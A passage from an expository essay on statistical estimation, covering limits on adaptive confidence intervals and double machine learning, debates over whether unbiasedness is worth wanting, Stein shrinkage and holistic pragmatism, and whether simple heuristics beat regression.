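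Mark Low proved in 1997 that confidence intervals can't adapt to an unknown degree of smoothness over the standard smoothness classes, and he and Tony Cai extended the result in 2004. Intervals can't adapt because an analyst can't detect a small bump at the point of interest from the data. An interval that is usually too short to include the top of the bump when the curve is flat will also usually be too short when the bump is there, and will then miss the true value. Armstrong and Kolesár note that some estimation methods, by contrast, do adapt to unknown smoothness. Intervals can do so only if the analyst rules out some curves in advance.

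### Can double machine learning be improved?

A related limit applies to the product of errors in double machine learning. In *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023) consider an analyst with two fitted nuisance functions and a bound on the error of each, but no other knowledge of the true functions. They prove that for several standard estimands, including one closely related to a treatment effect, no estimator's worst-case error shrinks faster than the product of the two bounds. If both bounds are 0.1, the worst-case error is at least of order 0.01. *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* (2024) concludes that when the product is larger than order $1/\sqrt n$, intervals whose width shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ require additional conditions.

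Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis (2025) show in *It's Hard to Be Normal* that, in the partially linear model, whether double machine learning can be improved on depends on the distribution of $V$, the unpredictable part of the treatment. If $V$ is normal, double machine learning has the best possible rate. If $V$ is not normal and is independent of the features, their new estimators use properties of its distribution, such as skewness, to further reduce the influence of the nuisance errors.

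Knowing where the errors come from can also help. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Models*, split each nuisance error into an approximation error $a$ and a stochastic error $s$, which comes from the limited sample. Double machine learning guarantees an error of order $(a_g+s_g)(a_m+s_m)$, on top of the usual $1/\sqrt n$. They prove that the best possible guarantee replaces this product with

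$$a_g a_m + \min\big\{a_m s_g + s_m^2,\; a_g s_m + s_g^2\big\}.$$

Suppose both approximation errors are zero and the stochastic errors are 0.05 and 0.2. The product is 0.01, but the best possible figure is 0.0025, because the analyst can rely on the function that is easier to learn. If all four errors are 0.05, the product is still 0.01 and the best possible figure is 0.0075, so there is little to gain. These improvements don't contradict the earlier lower bound, because the estimator can now use the function classes that the learners search as well as their finished predictions.

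The new results also change how an analyst should tune the learners. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally taming biases in black-box models for efficient semiparametric estimation*, show that when no method can learn $m$ at all, double machine learning has an error of order $a_g+s_g$, while their estimator reduces it to $a_g+s_g^2$. Ignoring constants, tuning a neural network from one of their examples for the best predictions with 10,000 cases makes $a_g$ and $s_g$ both about 0.046, which gives their estimator an error of about 0.048. A larger network, with $a_g = 0.01$ and $s_g = 0.1$, predicts worse but reduces the error in the estimated effect to 0.02.

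## Is unbiasedness worth wanting?

A valid confidence interval does not require zero bias, so anyone who insists on an unbiased estimator needs another reason. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether there is one.

### Right on average

An unbiased estimator is right on average over all the samples an analyst might have drawn. The analyst has only one of those samples, and the estimate from it can be absurd. *Unbiased estimators can be absurd* (2008) gives an example with car accidents, which analysts often model with a Poisson distribution. In one version, a town has $\lambda$ accidents a week on average. An analyst counts one week's accidents and wants to estimate the probability of none in the next two weeks, which is $e^{-2\lambda}$. If $\delta(x)$ is the estimate after $x$ accidents, zero bias means that

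$$\sum_{x=0}^{\infty}\delta(x)\,\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^x}{x!} = e^{-2\lambda}\quad\text{for every }\lambda.$$

Multiplying both sides by $e^{\lambda}$ leaves $e^{-\lambda}$ on the right, and its power series is $\sum(-1)^x\lambda^x/x!$. So $\delta(x)$ must be $(-1)^x$. The only unbiased estimate of the probability of two weeks without an accident is therefore 1 after 306 accidents and −1 after 307.

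Unbiasedness also disappears under nonlinear transformations. The usual sample variance is unbiased, but its square root underestimates the standard deviation on average, by 6 per cent for five normal observations.

An unbiased estimator can be less accurate than a biased one whatever the true parameter values are. Stein's theorem shows this for three or more means, but it also happens when estimating a single variance. For $n$ normal observations with an unknown mean, dividing the sum of squared deviations by $n-1$ gives an unbiased estimate of the variance, with a mean squared error of $2\sigma^4/(n-1)$. Dividing by $n+1$ gives a biased estimate with a mean squared error of $2\sigma^4/(n+1)$. With ten observations, the biased estimate's mean squared error is 18 per cent lower, whatever $\sigma$ is.

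### Gelman on economists' use of the word

The statistician Andrew Gelman makes a different complaint, that the estimates economists call unbiased usually aren't. In *Unbiasedness* (2015), the announcement of a talk to Princeton economists, he attributes this to how researchers select which analyses to perform and report. For example, suppose the training programme's true effect were 641 dollars, the same as the estimate's standard error, and researchers published only estimates at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The published estimates would average about 1,570 dollars, even though the estimator is unbiased.

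*There's No Such Thing As Unbiased Estimation* (2015), a blog post by Gelman, adds nonrandom samples and measurement error to the list. Gelman has the impression that many applied researchers regard unbiased estimates as safe and biased ones as risky. If no real estimate is unbiased, there is no safe choice, and researchers have to weigh the different sources of error anyway.

Researchers often accept bias in exchange for lower variance without mentioning it. In *Everyone's trading bias for variance at some point* (2013), Gelman observes that they reduce the variance of unbiased estimates by pooling many years of data, which makes the result unbiased only for an average over those years. As a caution, he cites a New York Times article about the Tea Party movement that relied on survey data going back to 1972, although the movement began in 2009. In *The bias variance tradeoff* (2011), he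 notes that advice against estimating effects in subgroups also amounts to preferring a biased estimate with less variance.

In comments on the Princeton talk, several econometricians said their field has taught the tradeoff for decades. Another commenter defended unbiasedness in causal research, arguing that investigators who tolerate confounding, such as an unrecorded difference in motivation between participants and nonparticipants, don't know how large the resulting bias is. A smaller standard error then makes the evidence look stronger than it is. This is a good reason to worry about confounding but a weaker reason to avoid shrinkage, because collecting more data usually reduces the bias from well-tuned shrinkage but not the bias from confounding.

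Gelman respects one other defence of unbiasedness, which is that a method biased even under ideal assumptions is already flawed before any of those assumptions fail. But researchers accept higher variance or pool data to get unbiasedness in the ideal case.

### Averaging many studies

The statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1954 that "a serious reason to prefer unbiased estimates seems never to have been proposed". (The forum thread *Why do statisticians care more about bias than mean square error?* quotes the remark from a textbook.) One possible reason is that averaging many studies cancels out the errors of unbiased estimates but not a bias that the studies share.

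Suppose each study estimates the same true mean of 1 with a variance of 1. For a single study, the best multiplier is 0.5. If $m$ research teams all halve their estimates, the average has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of $0.25/m$:

| Studies averaged | Error with unbiased estimates | Error with halved estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

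Averaging the unbiased estimates gives a lower error than averaging estimates that each team has scaled by the best multiplier for its own study, once there are more than $2+v/\theta^2$ studies, where $v$ is the variance of each unbiased estimate and $\theta$ is the true mean.

This is a serious reason to publish unbiased estimates along with their standard errors, but a weaker reason to base decisions on them. A reviewer who has all 100 unbiased estimates can average them first and shrink the average afterwards, and the best multiplier is then 0.99. The argument also assumes that researchers publish every study. If they published only the significant ones, the average in this example would approach 2.45, which is much further from the true value of 1 than the 0.5 that halving gives.

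### Judging a person by a group

Another reason to want unbiasedness is that an unbiased estimate relies only on the evidence from the case itself. Stigler notes that in 1923 the psychologist Truman Kelley described how to estimate ability more accurately by pulling test scores toward the average. Suppose luck accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores within each school, so that the best rule keeps 80 per cent of a pupil's distance from the school's average. If two pupils both score 130 and their schools average 100 and 120, the rule gives them 124 and 128, so the second pupil gets a higher estimate because of how other pupils did.

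If abilities and luck are both normally distributed, pupils at the first school who score 130 have an average ability of 124, so on average their raw scores are too high and the shrunken estimates are accurate. But the shrunken estimate is biased for a pupil there whose ability really is 130. That pupil would average 130 on repeated tests, but only 124 after shrinkage. An examination board could reasonably care more about being fair to that pupil than about minimizing the total squared error.

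The fairness argument applies to unbiased estimates for each individual, which empirical papers don't usually report. A population average also pools people, as Gelman and a commenter agree in the discussion of *There's No Such Thing As Unbiased Estimation*. The programme effect of 1,671 dollars could be an unbiased estimate of the average effect and still be badly wrong for most trainees.

### Batting averages and foreign cars

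Shrinkage also depends on how the analyst groups and records the cases. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, by Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, develops Efron and Morris's made-up example, which adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. If 40 per cent of a sample of cars are foreign, shrinkage pulls that figure toward the average of all 19 proportions, about 27 per cent. But the analyst could equally well have recorded that 60 per cent of the cars are domestic. Shrinkage would have pulled that figure down too, which would have raised the estimated share of foreign cars.

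With a sample of 45 cars, the formula that Efron and Morris used for the baseball players gives these results:

| Quantities in the problem | Estimated share of foreign cars | Clemente's estimated average |
|---|---|---|
| 18 players | – | .290 |
| 18 players and the share of foreign cars | 31% | .306 |
| 18 players and the share of domestic cars | 53% | .350 |

Clemente's estimate changes by up to 60 points, although nobody has learned anything about his batting. (That the last figure is close to his later .346 is luck.)

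Vassend and colleagues call an estimator *linearly invariant* if converting a quantity by a formula $a\theta+b$, for instance from a success rate to a failure rate, converts its estimate in the same way. An estimator is *translation invariant* if adding a constant to a quantity's measurements adds the same constant to its estimate. Unshrunk sample means meet both requirements. But Lawrence Brown proved in 1966 that with three or more quantities, and for a wide range of distributions and loss functions, some other estimator dominates even the best translation-invariant one. An analyst who wants the lowest total error therefore has to give up invariance. Under squared error, shrinkage still has a lower expected total error than no shrinkage however the data are coded, whether the analyst counts hits or misses, foreign cars or domestic ones.

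### Holistic pragmatism

Vassend and colleagues conclude that when an estimation problem has several parts, choosing whether to minimise the total error or the error of each part is a practical decision. They call this view *holistic pragmatism*. In their example, Ms. Multi-Tasker wants a low total error on three problems, while Mr. One-at-a-Timer cares about each problem for its own sake. They have the same data and background knowledge, yet she should shrink her estimates and he should report the unshrunk ones. If holistic pragmatism is right, the best estimate depends on a person's goals as well as the evidence, even when all those goals are about accuracy. This conflicts with the view, held by many philosophers, that evidence alone should determine what a person believes.

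This conflicts with a common form of Bayesianism, in which probabilities are rational degrees of belief. For a Bayesian who considers three quantities unrelated, the expected total loss is a sum of three terms with no variables in common. Minimising the total therefore means minimising each term separately, so grouping the quantities gains nothing. Bayesians also revise their beliefs only in response to evidence, but someone who switched from caring about each loss separately to caring about the total would have to change the estimates without new evidence.

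In practice the conflict is smaller than it sounds, because the James–Stein formula hardly moves the estimates unless the observations are close to the target. When they are, that is evidence that the true values are close to it too.

Holistic pragmatism also bears on the dispute between realists, who think that science aims at truth, and instrumentalists, who think that it aims at useful predictions. Model selection can seem to support instrumentalism, because a model the analyst knows to be false may predict better than a true one. Shrinkage is harder to assign to one side. Realists also have a reason to use it, because it brings estimates closer to the true values in total. But two realists with the same data may still report different numbers if one cares about the total error and the other about the error in each quantity.

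The goal makes no difference when the true means and variances are similar enough, because shrinkage then lowers or hardly changes the risk of every individual estimate. Vassend and colleagues suggest average heights in northern European countries as a likely case. They consider it an open problem how similar the means and variances must be.

The statisticians Perlman and Chaudhuri objected in 2012 that nobody should shrink estimates without prior information that points to a non-arbitrary target. Stein's theorem partly answers them, since shrinking toward any target fixed in advance, however arbitrary, lowers the total risk, even if only slightly. But shrinking toward a target that depends on the data can make the estimates worse. Perlman and Chaudhuri show that this happens on average when the analyst picks the target at random from a sphere centred on the observations.

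### Worst-case or average risk?

All these comparisons assume that an estimator with lower risk is better. The econometrician Aris Spanos rejects this assumption. He argues that the goal of estimation is to pinpoint the true value, and that choosing a biased estimator abandons that goal from the start. Vassend and colleagues reply that with finite data no estimator is likely to hit the true value, so it is reasonable to prefer a smaller expected error. Their reply seems right, and a biased estimator can also approach the true value as the data grow, as the James–Stein estimator does.

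People who accept risk as the measure still have to decide how to combine the risks at different possible truths. Minimax theory takes the largest. A Bayesian takes an average, weighted by a prior distribution. Consider again a single estimate with variance 1, which the analyst could halve. If the prior for the true mean is normal with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, halving has an average risk of

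$$0.25+0.25\,\tau^2.$$

The average risk of halving is below the unbiased estimate's risk of 1 whenever $\tau$ is less than 1.73. Halving fails the worst-case standard whatever the prior, because the true mean might be 1,000. That standard seems too cautious for an analyst who knows that effects in the field are small. But an analyst who halves the estimate because they trust a prior with $\tau=1$ will have a risk of 25.25 if the true mean is 10.

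Gelman argues in *The bias variance tradeoff* that for a Bayesian, the model determines a best estimate, so the right amount of bias isn't a matter of taste. People can still disagree about which model to use. The minimax standard leaves room for similar disagreement, because someone has to choose the class of possible truths.

The choice between worst-case and average risk matters less when estimating many similar quantities, because the James–Stein estimator is minimax and its average risk is close to that of a Bayesian who knows the spread of the true values. No such compromise exists for a single quantity. Worst-case risk then makes more sense for a regulator whose rule has to work in unforeseen situations, while average risk makes more sense for an analyst with a long record of similar problems.

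### Do biased minds make better inferences?

Psychologists often call a person's judgement biased when it departs from a rule of logic or probability, and much research since the 1970s has blamed such departures on mental shortcuts, or *heuristics*. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) defend these shortcuts using the statistical meaning of "bias". They argue that people usually learn from a few noisy experiences, so variance is their main problem, and a rule that ignores information can have much lower variance.

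Their main example is *take-the-best*, a rule for guessing which of two cities is larger. The person goes through the cues in order of how often each has pointed to the right answer, and stops at the first that distinguishes the cities. If that cue is a major-league soccer team, the person picks the city that has one and ignores the remaining cues. In another rule, *tallying*, the person counts the cues in favour of each city and gives them all equal weight.

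Across 20 data sets on topics such as school dropout rates and house prices, both rules predicted new cases better on average than multiple regression, although regression fitted the training data better. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for regression. For city populations, take-the-best also did better than a nearest-neighbour method and two kinds of decision tree at every sample size. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a similar result for dividing money equally among the available funds. Compared with 14 methods that estimated optimal portfolios from ten years of data, equal division ranked first on one risk-adjusted measure of returns and fifth on another.

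The subtitle of Gigerenzer and Brighton's paper, "Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences", goes beyond what their simulations show. They compared take-the-best with a variant that accounts for dependencies between cues when ordering them. Take-the-best did better in one artificial environment and worse in another. It had practically no bias in either, and nearly all the difference in performance came from variance. The simulations therefore support ignoring information in some environments, but they don't show a gain from bias.

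Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reply that ignoring information is never the best policy if a person can give it less weight instead. They study a form of ridge regression in which the analyst knows the sign of each cue's weight. In Bayesian terms, each weight has a prior shaped like half a normal curve, with scale $\eta$, and a smaller $\eta$ means a stronger penalty. As $\eta$ approaches zero, the prior overwhelms the data, and every weight approaches the same size, $\eta\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Tallying, which adds up cues with equal weights, is therefore the limit of this regression under an infinite penalty.

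On the same 20 data sets, a penalty between zero and infinity always gave the best predictions, whatever the size of the training sample. Tallying did worse than even regression without a penalty, because the regression no longer had to learn the signs. This fits the theory of ridge regression, since an infinite penalty would be ideal only if every cue should have the same weight. Tallying does have the advantage of needing no tuning, whereas a person has to find a good penalty from the same few cases. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) builds on the connection by using human heuristics as priors for penalised regression, which gives analysts a less arbitrary target than zero for shrinking the weights.

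Gigerenzer, with Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), has also taken a more qualified view of simplicity in *Is Ockham’s razor losing its edge?*. They conclude that complex models are sometimes essential for scientific progress, partly because models with more parameters than data have turned out to predict surprisingly well.

Researchers also dispute whether people use these heuristics. In one experiment, 28 German students guessed which of two American cities was larger. Gigerenzer and Brighton concluded that most students consistently followed the *recognition heuristic*, picking the city whose name they knew. In *Homo heuristicus outnumbered* (2011), Hilbig and Richter objected that a student who recognises Boston may also know about its universities. The students picked the recognised city 91 per cent of the time, but Hilbig and Richter estimated that they relied on recognition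 alone only 80 per cent of the time, and that 20 of the 28 did so too rarely to count as consistent users. After allowing for occasional slips, Hilbig and Richter found that the heuristic better described nine students, a model with additional knowledge better described twelve, and neither was clearly better for the other seven. Brighton and Gigerenzer replied in *Towards Competitive Instead of Biased Testing of Heuristics* (2011) that their critics had neither specified nor tested a rival account of how people combine what they know. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) still described the strategies people use in such comparisons as "widely contested".
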